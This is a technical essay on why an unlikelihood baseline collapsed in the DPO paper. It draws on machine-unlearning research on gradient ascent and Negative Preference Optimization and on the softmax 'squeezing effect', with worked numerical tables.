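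Rafailov and colleagues write that the baseline generally fails on "more complex problems such as summarization and dialogue", but they don't report how many outputs were meaningless, and they print no dialogue sample. They also give no win rate for the baseline, although they could have had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones, as it did for the other methods at temperatures from 0 to 1. Human raters judged even the PPO model at temperature 1.0, which did worst in the human study and won only 17% of its comparisons with the same model at temperature 0.

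The paper also doesn't state the α, the learning rate or the number of steps behind the two summaries. Its default settings for DPO are a batch of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rises gradually to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps, but it's unclear whether the baseline used them. If it did, it collapsed at the same learning rate at which Jiang and colleagues got normal English with the original loss. The models, data and losses differ too much for the comparison to prove anything, but it makes it a little less likely that the collapse was simply due to too high a learning rate.

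There is little reason to doubt that the collapse occurred. Leaving the failed baseline off the plots didn't help DPO, since a curve near zero would have made DPO look even better. But two samples from unspecified runs can't show that the baseline fails on summaries at every α and every learning rate. A run with α = 0.05, for example, might have produced good summaries. For dialogue, the paper states that the baseline collapsed but gives no samples.

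### The authors' two explanations

Rafailov and colleagues give two explanations for the failure. In the section that derives DPO, they attribute it to the missing weight. DPO multiplies the update from each pair by a weight that shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred response more than the reference model does. They write that their experiments "suggest the importance of this weighting", and cite the two summaries as examples of what can happen without it. In the appendix, they say they "believe" the meaningless responses result from "unconstrained likelihood *minimization*".

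The explanations overlap because removing the weight is one way to leave the minimisation unconstrained. The weight is the only part of DPO's gradient that involves the reference model, so a method without it doesn't compare the current model with its starting point.

The two explanations still lead to different predictions. If DPO's weight is essential, any method that weights every pair equally should risk collapse, even with some other restraint, whereas if the problem is the lack of a constraint, other restraints should work just as well. One could test this by keeping the baseline's equal weighting and either adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model or replacing log p(dispreferred) with the 2019 per-token term. Either change would restrain the minimisation without DPO's weight, but the paper reports neither experiment.

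Comparing DPO with the baseline at α = 1 would test the weight if everything else were the same, but the paper does not establish that it was. It states that DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, but does not include the baseline in that list. The baseline's α is also unknown. The paper is suitably cautious in both places, using "suggest" in one and "believe" in the other. Later readers who cite it as proof that unconstrained minimisation causes collapse overstate its claim.

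Neither explanation accounts for the IMDb runs, where the baseline also lacked the weight and had an unbounded loss. Some difference in the tasks, the models or the data must be responsible, unless the reviews were also deteriorating in ways the plot did not capture.

### What else differed between the tasks

The table lists the known differences. For TL;DR and the dialogues, Rafailov and colleagues used the same models as for the other methods.

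| | IMDb reviews | TL;DR summaries | Helpful and Harmless dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2-large, 774 million parameters | GPT-J, 6 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion |
| Prompt | First 2–8 tokens of a review | A Reddit post | A user's query |
| Writer of the pairs | The model itself, before preference training | A different but similarly trained model | A large, unidentified model |
| Judge of the pairs | A sentiment classifier | Human raters | Human raters |
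| Evidence on the baseline | Reward and divergence at four values of α | Two samples | The authors' statement |

Rafailov and colleagues point to the complexity of summarisation and dialogue. This is plausible up to a point, because almost any sentence about a film is an acceptable continuation of "I saw this", while a summary has to match a particular post. A slightly damaged model could therefore produce acceptable text on IMDb and fail on TL;DR. But complexity explains poor summaries better than it explains a hundred repetitions of "when", which would be nonsense as a film review too.

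Response length may have contributed to the collapse, because training pushes down the probability of each token, so a longer response receives more pushes. The paper doesn't state how long the IMDb continuations were, so readers can't tell whether they were shorter than the summaries.

A more interesting possible explanation is that the summary pairs were labelled less consistently. On IMDb, a single classifier labelled every pair, and the dispreferred text was always the less positive one. A model can make such texts less likely by avoiding negative words, without harming its grammar. In the DPO paper's human study, two raters comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's agreed only 65% of the time. If the raters of the training data disagreed as often, the model had no such simple difference between preferred and dispreferred summaries to learn. The easiest way left to make the dispreferred ones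 less likely might then be to damage something that all summaries need. The DPO paper does not test this conjecture, but one could test it on IMDb by assigning some of the labels at random.

The origin of the pairs may also explain the collapse. On IMDb, the negative examples were on-policy at the start of training, since the model had just written them. On the other two tasks, another model had written both responses. For the dialogues, the initial fine-tuning on preferred responses reduced this mismatch, but it did less to make the dispreferred responses typical of what the model would write. Other experiments are a better test than these three tasks of whether off-policy negatives are more dangerous.

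The amount of data is a less likely explanation. In batches of 64, one pass through the IMDb pairs takes about 2,340 steps and one pass through the dialogues about 2,660. Unless the number of passes was very different, the baseline had nearly as many steps in which to collapse on IMDb as on the dialogues. The models also differed in size, but there is no obvious reason why one with six billion parameters should collapse more easily than one with 774 million.

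The comparison can't single out a cause because it covers only three tasks, and they differ in many ways. Running the baseline on IMDb with another model's reviews, or on TL;DR with the model's own summaries, would have narrowed the possible causes considerably.

### Other runs on preference data

"Unlikelihood" is still used as a name for a baseline on preference data. The code repository *Unified-Language-Model-Alignment* lists it beside DPO and PPO among the methods its developers tested on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, using Vicuna, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. The name alone doesn't show which of the two losses a project uses, and the list doesn't show how well the method worked.

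A study first released in February 2023, shortly before the DPO paper, provides human ratings. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) proposed training a model on sequences that contain a good and a bad answer, each labelled as such, and then prompting it for a good one. One baseline combined supervised fine-tuning on well-rated responses with an unlikelihood loss on badly rated ones. The paper gives no formula for this loss but cites the 2019 papers by Welleck and by Li, so it was presumably log(1 − p) for each token.

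The data included comparisons of TL;DR summaries and Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the same sources as in the DPO paper, and 19,578 comparisons of answers from WebGPT, a question-answering project. The models were GPT-J, again, and OPT. Liu and colleagues hired 75 people to compare each baseline's output with that of Chain of Hindsight. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each baseline won or tied. "Coherence" means how easy a summary is to read on its own, and the "overall" column averages coherence, accuracy and coverage.

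| Baseline | Summaries, overall: won / tied | Summaries, coherence: won / tied | Dialogue: won / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 19.9 / 22.6 | 15.6 / 18.5 | 15.2 / 35.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.2 / 27.9 | 30.5 / 25.6 | 19.1 / 41.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with unlikelihood | 21.4 / 17.0 | 21.8 / 15.8 | 13.9 / 30.0 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 30.8 / 24.0 | 31.6 / 20.5 | 23.4 / 39.8 |

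Adding the unlikelihood loss clearly did harm, removing most of the benefit of fine-tuning on summaries and leaving the dialogue model slightly worse than one with no fine-tuning. The comparison is indirect, because raters never saw two baselines side by side, but the pattern is the same on both tasks.

The unlikelihood model did not collapse on summarisation. Raters found its summaries at least as coherent as those of Chain of Hindsight in 37.6% of cases. Summaries that only repeated the word "when" would hardly ever win or tie on coherence. The model also did slightly better on coherence than the pretrained model.

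Liu and colleagues also ran an automatic test of how accurately each model could pick out the preferred dialogue in a pair. Adding unlikelihood to supervised fine-tuning made accuracy worse, which is puzzling because training that specifically lowers the probability of badly rated dialogues ought to have improved it. They concluded that the loss "hurts model generation ability", but choosing between two existing dialogues is not generation. They don't explain why accuracy fell, and it is hard to guess without knowing the formula for the loss or the weight on it.

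The study's unlikelihood baseline probably used a different formula from the DPO paper's, and the training setup also differed. Liu and colleagues gave every method an extra term that maximised the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, which would counteract any drift towards gibberish. They also tuned each baseline's settings carefully, which would have steered them away from a learning rate that produced garbage. On the same kinds of preference data, unlikelihood made their model somewhat worse, while the DPO paper's version made its model collapse. The change from log(1 − p) to log p could explain the difference, but so could the extra term or the tuning.

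## Why the push against a response never fades

Rafailov and colleagues blamed the collapse on "unconstrained likelihood minimization" but did not explain how a loss without a lower limit would lead to meaningless text. Much of the explanation follows from the formulas alone, and research on machine unlearning has tested it far more thoroughly than the DPO paper did.

### A loss with no minimum

The logarithm of a probability has no lowest value. It is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01, −13.8 at one in a million and −230 at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Training that minimises log p can never finish, because making the unwanted text even less probable always lowers the loss. The 2019 loss, −log(1 − p), has almost reached its minimum once p is 0.01.

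The missing minimum matters more because likelihood minimisation does not slow down as the probability falls. The derivative of log p with respect to log p is 1 at every probability, whereas the derivative of the 2019 loss is p/(1 − p), which shrinks towards 0 as p falls. The table also gives the downward push on the token's own logit, which is 1 − p for likelihood minimisation and p for the 2019 loss.

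| Probability of the unwanted token | Push on log p, likelihood minimisation | Push on log p, 2019 loss | Push on the logit, likelihood minimisation | Push on the logit, 2019 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

Suppose again that the logits are the parameters and the learning rate is 1. Likelihood minimisation lowers a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.000001 in five to ten steps, depending on how the other tokens share the remaining probability. The 2019 loss needs between half a million and a million steps. It also never stops pushing the probability down, but hardly any fine-tuning run is long enough for that to matter.

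The DPO paper's baseline also raises the probability of the preferred response, but that half of the loss has a limit. A preferred summary with a log-probability of −80 can gain at most 80, because no probability exceeds 1, while the dispreferred summary's log-probability can fall without limit. A small α delays this imbalance but doesn't remove it. At α = 0.05, a fall of 1,600 lowers the loss as much as the largest possible gain on the preferred summary. The loss can also fall when the preferred response becomes less likely. At α = 1, an update that lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 10 and the dispreferred one's by 30 reduces the loss by 20.

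Long responses may make this worse, because they receive more pushes and each push on a logit grows as its token becomes less probable. For the 60-token summary from the first section, the pushes total about 29 at the start of training and rise towards 60 as training succeeds. A 120-token summary would receive twice as much. With the 2019 loss, the total for the 60-token summary starts at about 31 and falls towards zero.

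### Gradient ascent in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of certain training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their data. The examples to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data are the retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set by minimising the average log p of its texts. This is equivalent to the DPO paper's baseline with only the term for dispreferred responses.

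Ascent is meant to undo the earlier descent, but it does so only roughly. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that the result of training depends on the path it took, and ascent does not retrace that path.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 invented the authors, so no model can have learned about them in earlier training. Developers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the dataset is small, they can also train a model on only the remaining authors, which shows what perfect forgetting would look like.

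TOFU measures success by *model utility* and *forget quality*. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from applying three measures to each of three sets: the retained authors, real authors and general facts. The measures are the probability of the correct answer, its overlap with the model's own answer, and how probable correct answers are relative to false ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the one trained without the forgotten authors. Zhang and colleagues counted values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, since the test then shows no significant difference between the two models.

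They trained Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. With gradient ascent alone, model utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality improved briefly, then fell, while the KL divergence from the initial model rose sharply and the model began to write gibberish. This took very few updates, since ten epochs of the 5% task amount to about 60 steps, and in the 1% task forget quality peaked at the sixth step.

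The outputs are better evidence of collapse than a utility of zero, because utility is a harmonic mean of nine scores and is close to zero as soon as one of them is. Zhang and colleagues note that models trained by gradient ascent tend to repeat words or write gibberish, much like the DPO paper's summaries made of "when". The gibberish quoted in their paper comes from a version that also maximised the likelihood of the retain set, with equal weight on both terms, so raising the likelihood of good text was not enough to prevent this. That version is close in form to the DPO paper's baseline at α = 1, except that its good and bad texts answer different questions.

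The learning rate was ten times the DPO paper's default, but that may not explain the damage. If the baseline in that paper used the default settings, a single pass through the dialogue data gave it more than forty times as many steps to drift.

To explain the collapse, Zhang and colleagues use a toy classifier that multiplies an input x by a vector θ for each label and applies softmax to the results. Training the classifier to forget an example lowers log p, where p is the probability it gives the example's true label. The gradient of log p with respect to that label's vector is (1 − p)x, which is nearly x once p is close to zero. Each step then subtracts nearly ηx from the vector, where η is the learning rate, however small p already is. If x has length 1 and η is 0.1, the label's logit falls by about 0.1 per step, or by about 100 over a thousand steps. Zhang and colleagues call this linear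 divergence and consider it a main reason for the collapse.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Their remedy, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), takes the DPO loss and leaves out the preferred response. With p for the current model's probability of an unwanted response and p(ref) for the reference model's, the loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p / p(ref))^β).

It cannot fall below zero. The positive number β controls how soon the push fades.

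To find the gradient, let R be log p − log p(ref). The loss is then (2/β) × log(1 + exp(βR)), and its derivative with respect to R is 2 exp(βR) / (1 + exp(βR)). Since the reference model is frozen, R changes exactly as log p does. The NPO gradient is therefore the gradient of log p multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p(ref)^β).

At the start of training, p equals p(ref) and W is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. DPO has a similar weight, which also depends on the preferred response. As β approaches zero, W stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

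The table shows the weight at β = 0.1, the value used in both *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026). For the step counts, suppose that one update at full weight lowers the response's log-probability by 1.

| Fall in log-probability | NPO weight | Steps with gradient ascent | Steps with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | about 14 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
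| 100 | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

For the first ten units the two methods hardly differ. After that, gradient ascent keeps its pace and NPO nearly comes to a halt.

Gradient ascent pushes harder on long responses, whereas NPO's push on them fades sooner because its weight depends on the log-probability of the whole response. If every token becomes half as likely, the weight is still 0.67 for a 10-token response but only 0.03 for a 60-token one. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that one very improbable token is enough to switch off the push on the entire response.

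Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple case, NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. The model is a two-class logistic regression with at least as many input dimensions as examples to forget, and the examples must be nearly unrelated to one another. The distance from the initial model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

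The theorem measures this distance on the forget examples, so it doesn't cover the rest of the model's behaviour, where a language model's collapse would show. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues used AdamW in the TOFU experiments, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If the push fades for all examples at once, AdamW partly cancels the fading, although an example the model has forgotten still contributes less to the update than one it hasn't.

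### NPO against gradient ascent

The first comparison used an artificial two-class task with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Gradient ascent and NPO both came very close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps. On the retain set, gradient ascent then drifted away from the retrained model without limit, even with a retain loss, while NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and levelled off. NPO did this at ten times the learning rate used for gradient ascent, which Zhang and colleagues had to set low enough to keep training stable for 2,000 steps.

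The TOFU results are averages over five random seeds, with each method taken at the epoch where its forget quality was highest. The table lists the methods that achieved meaningful forgetting.

| Share of authors to forget | Methods with forget quality above 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1% | All three NPO variants and some of the other methods |
| 5% | Only NPO variants |
| 10% | No method without NPO; NPO with a retain loss also kept most of its utility |
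| 20% and 30% | Only NPO with a retain loss |
| 50% | NPO with a retain loss of weight 5 (at weight 1, about 0.001) |
| 90% | NPO with a retain loss of weight 12 |

In the last two cases, the reweighted versions also kept model utility above 0.55. A model trained with NPO and a retain loss answered questions about the authors it was trained to forget in fluent sentences with wrong facts, and answered other questions correctly. Increasing the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 even improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

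That result also shows how much NPO depends on the retain loss. NPO slows the divergence but doesn't stop it, because the logarithm of the number of steps grows without limit. Other researchers have seen models trained with NPO deteriorate badly. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025), ten epochs of NPO on the 5% task reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) lists scores on news articles from MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. The original model scored 55.2 for knowledge of the retained articles. That score fell to 0.0 after either gradient ascent or NPO alone, and to 40.5 after NPO with a retain loss.

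Zhou and colleagues blame penalising every word of an answer, including words such as "the" and "is" that all other answers need. To check this, they had GPT-4 pick out the words that carried the unwanted information and applied NPO only to those. Utility still dropped by 74%, and the model got worse at predicting the ordinary words too, although the loss no longer applied to them. Only training the model to keep predicting the ordinary words slowed the decline. Penalising whole responses therefore causes some of the harm, but much of it affects words that the loss doesn't penalise.

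### Gradient ascent and NPO in 2025 and 2026

Both methods remain standard comparisons. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, which introduces a new benchmark, includes both among its baselines. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NPO as widely used. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared code framework for unlearning research, rates NPO's training as more stable than gradient ascent with a retain loss.

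Researchers now treat the collapse of gradient ascent as a known fault to work around. In *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs*, NPO runs for ten epochs at five times the learning rate of gradient ascent, which stops after two and a half epochs because ten would destroy the model's utility. Yin and colleagues left gradient ascent out of their main comparison of 14 methods. When they applied it to a model that had already been through unlearning, the model's loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds within about ten steps. Some newer methods avoid the problem by design. *BLADE* (2026), for example, proposes a loss whose gradient is exactly zero once the model's next-token probabilities are spread evenly enough.

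NPO's fading push has also drawn criticism. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does, and *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) warns that NPO may leave unwanted knowledge in place. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured the correct word at the most uncertain point of a forgotten answer. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the unlearned model favoured it more than a model that had never seen the data. Fine-tuning on only 20 of the forgotten examples restored much of the rest.

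Yin and colleagues then added a loss that keeps pushing until the model reaches a set target. Averaged over the 14 methods, overlap with the forgotten answers after such fine-tuning fell from 0.41 to 0.18, but model utility also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11. A persistent push seems to reduce utility even when it has a definite end.

The evidence against gradient ascent is mixed, though, and an unbounded loss evidently doesn't make every run collapse. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Yin and colleagues report a utility of 0.47 for gradient ascent with a retain loss and 0.30 for NPO. At eight billion parameters, however, gradient ascent with a retain loss wrecked the model's general knowledge. In one TOFU task in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), the two methods with retain losses kept similar overlap with the correct answers on the retain set, at 82% and 87%.

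### From a missing minimum to meaningless text

A developer can stop an unbounded run before the model collapses, but the model may not have forgotten the target data by then. In *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), gradient ascent left an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a utility between 0.57 and 0.64 in both TOFU settings. Its forget quality was 0.000 with every random seed, while NPO achieved meaningful forgetting in all its runs, so gradient ascent probably preserved the model by changing it too little. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best time to stop. Even at its best epoch, gradient ascent never reached meaningful forgetting on the 5% and 10% tasks.

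However, those are failures at making a model forget, which is a demanding goal. Someone training on preference pairs doesn't need the model to become indistinguishable from one never trained on the dispreferred summaries. They only need somewhat better summaries, which a short run might produce. Early stopping is therefore a fair reply to the claim that minimising likelihood must end in nonsense, although it doesn't explain why longer runs end that way.

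A loss can also fall for ever in a harmless direction. Suppose a dispreferred summary begins with "Girlfriend", and the model gives that opening word a probability of 0.02. If training lowers the probability to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and changes nothing else, the summary's log-probability falls by 226. The other opening words share the 2% that "Girlfriend" lost, and the model's summaries are as readable as before. Lowering the probability further, to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, would not affect the output. Similarly, in the two-class case behind Zhang and colleagues' theorem, a classifier that moves away from one label for ever becomes certain of the other, which is still a valid output even if it is the wrong label.

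At a log-probability of −80, the model would almost never write the exact dispreferred summary, before or after training, so making that summary rarer cannot by itself ruin the output. The damage must come from changes in the probability of other text. The unbounded objective explains why training keeps pushing the summary's likelihood down, but explaining the collapse also requires a premise about where the probability goes.

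That premise doesn't follow from the loss. Wang and colleagues note that minimising log p "specifies no learning target", yet they found signs that negative training moves a model toward particular outputs. They took the answers that a model wrote at the end of NPO training on TOFU and checked, at every tenth step of the run, whether the next update would make those answers more likely. It did at each checkpoint, with models of one and three billion parameters. To some extent this is bound to happen, because the updates together produced the final model, but individual updates could still have made those answers less likely, and none of the ones checked did.

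*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) gives one example of where this push can lead. After gradient ascent or NPO on hazardous biology, the model put nearly all the probability for the first token of its multiple-choice answers on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, instead of spreading it over plausible options as before. The lack of a minimum in the gradient ascent loss cannot explain why those tokens gained probability, and the same concentration appeared under NPO, whose loss cannot fall below zero.

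## Where the removed probability goes

Lowering one token's probability makes other tokens more likely, and softmax determines which ones. When the penalised token is already rare, likelihood minimisation moves probability towards the most likely of the other tokens. Much of that probability comes from tokens that the loss does not penalise.

### One step of likelihood minimisation

Treat the logits as the parameters again. Likelihood minimisation reverses the sign of the derivatives of log p(y) from the first section, so with a learning rate of η,

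change in z(y) = −η × (1 − p(y)),

change in z(i) = +η × p(i) for every other token i.

If y is already rare, its logit falls by almost the learning rate η. All the other logits rise, each in proportion to its token's current probability. The logit of the most likely of these tokens rises the most, so its probability must rise whatever the value of η, because the probabilities add up to one.

When training lowers the probability of one token, each of the others may gain or lose probability. Suppose that after "My girlfriend and I" the model has four possible next tokens, and a dispreferred summary continues with the least likely one, "met". The table shows how the probabilities change when training lowers log p("met") with a learning rate of 1.

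| | broke | moved | argued | met (penalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Change in logit, first step | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.95 |
| Probability after 1 step | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| After 2 steps | 0.665 | 0.243 | 0.089 | 0.003 |
| After 3 steps | 0.760 | 0.182 | 0.057 | 0.0007 |
| After 5 steps | 0.925 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.00002 |
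| After 7 steps | 0.987 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.0000005 |
| For comparison: 2019 loss, after 1 step | 0.505 | 0.300 | 0.149 | 0.047 |

The logits of "moved" and "argued" go up, but both tokens lose probability because the logit of "broke" goes up more. In the first step, the probability of "broke" rises by 0.079. Only 0.036 of that comes from "met", and the rest comes from "moved" and "argued", which are not penalised. By the second step, "met" has little probability left to lose, and nearly nine-tenths of the gain for "broke" comes from the other two tokens.

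For small steps, a simple rule decides which of the other tokens gain. The change in log p(i) is approximately

η × (p(i) − T), where T = Σ p(j)² − p(y)

and the sum runs over all tokens, including y. A token gains if its probability is above T and loses if it is below. In the example, T is 0.365 − 0.05 = 0.315, so "moved", at 0.30, just misses. (A learning rate of 1 is not small, and at that rate the threshold is about 0.35.)

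The threshold T is high when one token dominates and the penalised token is rare. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 and the penalised token one in a million, T is at least 0.81 and only the top token gains probability. If 50 tokens are equally likely and one of them is penalised, T is zero and the other 49 all gain.

Penalising the most likely token has a different effect at first. T is then never above zero, so a small step raises the probability of every other token. If training penalises "broke" in the example instead of "met", one step gives probabilities of 0.324, 0.433, 0.186 and 0.056, and the other three tokens all gain. But once "broke" is no longer the most likely token, the runner-up, "moved", starts to take probability from the others. After four steps "moved" is at 0.86, and "argued" and "met" are both below where they started.

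The 2019 loss moves the probabilities in the table in the same direction as likelihood minimisation, but barely changes them. Its gradient here equals the likelihood-minimisation gradient multiplied by the fading factor p(y)/(1 − p(y)), which starts at 1/19. The 2019 loss would need about 40 steps to make "met" as rare as likelihood minimisation makes it in one step, and more than 20,000 to match five.

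Softmax moves probability towards the most likely token under either loss, and the missing minimum determines how far this goes. The same applies to Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), whose gradient is also that of log p times a weight. This helps explain why *Unlearners Can Lie* found the same concentration on a few tokens under gradient ascent and NPO.

### Preference pairs before and after they diverge

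The unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper also raises the probability of the preferred response. This may offset the downward push on the rejected response, depending on whether both pushes act at the same point in a text.

Suppose both summaries in a pair start with "My girlfriend and I", and the next word is "moved" in the preferred one and "met" in the dispreferred one. Both updates then act on the same four logits. Raising log p("moved") changes each logit by −ηp(i), plus η for "moved" itself. Lowering log p("met") at α = 1 changes each by +ηp(i), minus η for "met" itself. The p(i) terms cancel, so the logit of "moved" rises by η, that of "met" falls by η, and the other two don't change.

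With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become 0.337 for "broke", 0.550 for "moved", 0.101 for "argued" and 0.012 for "met". "Broke" and "argued" shrink by the same factor, so "broke" gains no advantage from having been the most likely word. Repeating the step indefinitely would push the probability of "moved" towards 1. The rater's choice supports that word, so an unbounded loss is harmless at this position.

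When α is 1, the two pushes cancel completely at the earlier positions, where both summaries have the same word. If α is below 1, some of the upward push remains at all the shared positions and acts as ordinary maximum likelihood training.

After the first difference, the pushes no longer cancel, because the dispreferred summary continues from "My girlfriend and I met", a context that doesn't occur in the preferred one. Training pushes down each later token of the dispreferred summary with no preferred token to balance it, so the four-token table applies there. The preferred summary gets ordinary maximum likelihood training in its own contexts. Two 32-token summaries that share their first three words have three positions where the pushes cancel, one where they balance, and 28 where training only minimises the likelihood of the dispreferred summary's tokens.

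DPO multiplies both halves of this update by the same weight, so its pairs have the same balanced and unbalanced positions. We can therefore learn something about the baseline from measurements on DPO.

These effects are derived for free logits rather than measured on a language model. If every context had its own logits, the damage would hardly matter, because it would only affect what the model writes after "My girlfriend and I met", which training has just made the model very unlikely to write. In a language model, contexts share parameters, so the damage can spread to other contexts. Sharing can also help, since raising the probability of a preferred response may offset the effect of lowering that of a dispreferred response in a similar context.

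### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this movement of probability the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, which appeared at ICLR in 2025. Ren restates the analysis in the thesis cited earlier. Several groups had found that preferred and dispreferred responses both became less likely during DPO training, and Ren and Sutherland saw the same in almost every other response they tracked. They therefore asked where the probability had gone.

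Ren and Sutherland's proof concerns a classifier that turns an input into a fixed feature vector, multiplies it by trainable weights to get a logit for each class, and applies softmax. One training step changes the logits according to the formulas above, with η multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. They prove that a step penalising one class always lowers that class's probability and raises that of the most likely other class. For the remaining classes, they describe trends rather than prove a result. These classes tend to lose more probability when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalised class is less likely, as the threshold T also implies.

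They illustrated this with 50 classes, five features and a learning rate of 0.5, taking a single step in each case:

- With all classes at about 0.02, penalising one of them spread its probability evenly over the others.
- With most of the probability on classes 5 to 11, penalising the favourite, class 11, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. The unlikely classes hardly changed.
- With the same starting distribution, penalising class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised class 11 a great deal and pushed down everything else, including classes 6, 9 and 10.

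The last case is the strangest because class 42 had almost no probability to lose, so the probability that class 11 gained had to come from classes that the training signal did not concern. The step was still nearly full size, since its size depends on 1 − p. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 classes, but Ren and Sutherland suggest that this might be due to a larger effective learning rate, so it isn't clear evidence about vocabulary size.

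Two later papers reproduced the effect in similar classifiers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* used a three-class classifier. Training favoured class 0 for ten epochs and then penalised class 1. The probabilities of classes 1 and 2 both fell, and only the probability of class 0 rose.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeat Ren and Sutherland's cases with up to 1,000 classes and report the same pattern. They use this to motivate a remedy that weakens the push on responses that are already unlikely. They describe "extreme squeezing" when the penalised class is rare, but the only figure they give for it is a change of about 0.000003. Such a small change would make sense if the favourite already had nearly all the probability, since little would be left to move to it.

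These reproductions confirm the algebra, which was hardly in doubt. They say nothing about how much squeezing occurs in a language model.

### Measurements on language models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO, using 5,000 preference pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset and 5,000 from UltraFeedback. To see where the removed probability went, they tracked the probabilities of the responses in 500 of the pairs, along with those of rephrasings, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

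The probability of rephrased dispreferred responses fell faster than that of rephrased preferred ones, as one would expect if changing the probability of a response shifts similar text in the same direction. But the probability of unrelated responses also fell quickly, much faster than during supervised fine-tuning at a similar learning rate. Similarity to the dispreferred response could not explain such a broad decline.

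The removed probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At every position in a preferred response, Ren and Sutherland took the token to which the model currently assigned the highest probability, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the responses it was trained on only from about −130 to −90.

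This is good evidence that the predictions became more peaked. It is weaker evidence that tokens that were already likely gained probability, because the measure uses the most likely token at the time of measurement, which may not have been the most likely before training. The total would also rise if a previously rare token gained most of the probability at some position.

Ren and Sutherland also varied conditions that should affect squeezing. Models that had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO had more peaked predictions, and their responses then lost probability faster during DPO. In another test, they included the dispreferred responses as well as the preferred ones in the supervised stage, so that DPO would no longer be lowering the probability of responses that were already very unlikely. The probability of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO, and the most likely tokens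 gained less.

This change also improved the answers after DPO. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku compared answers from the two versions of a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. Before DPO, the version that had also been trained to imitate dispreferred responses won about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude. Because the change targeted the proposed cause, this result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the curves alone, but it isn't conclusive, since training on twice as many responses could have helped in other ways.

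Mouiche and Bahi had less success with the same intervention, adding dispreferred responses to the supervised stage. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9, dispreferred responses by 26.4 and unrelated responses by 27.6, while raising that of the most likely tokens by 5.9. With the intervention, the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 20.3, but that of preferred responses still fell by 12.2.

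The effect also varied a lot between models. On Helpful and Harmless, preferred responses fell by 6.2 with Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback they became slightly more likely with LLaMA-7B. Training seems to have changed LLaMA-7B little overall, since even its dispreferred responses fell by only 0.9 on Helpful and Harmless. The model may be less prone to squeezing, or the training may have been too weak to show whether it is.

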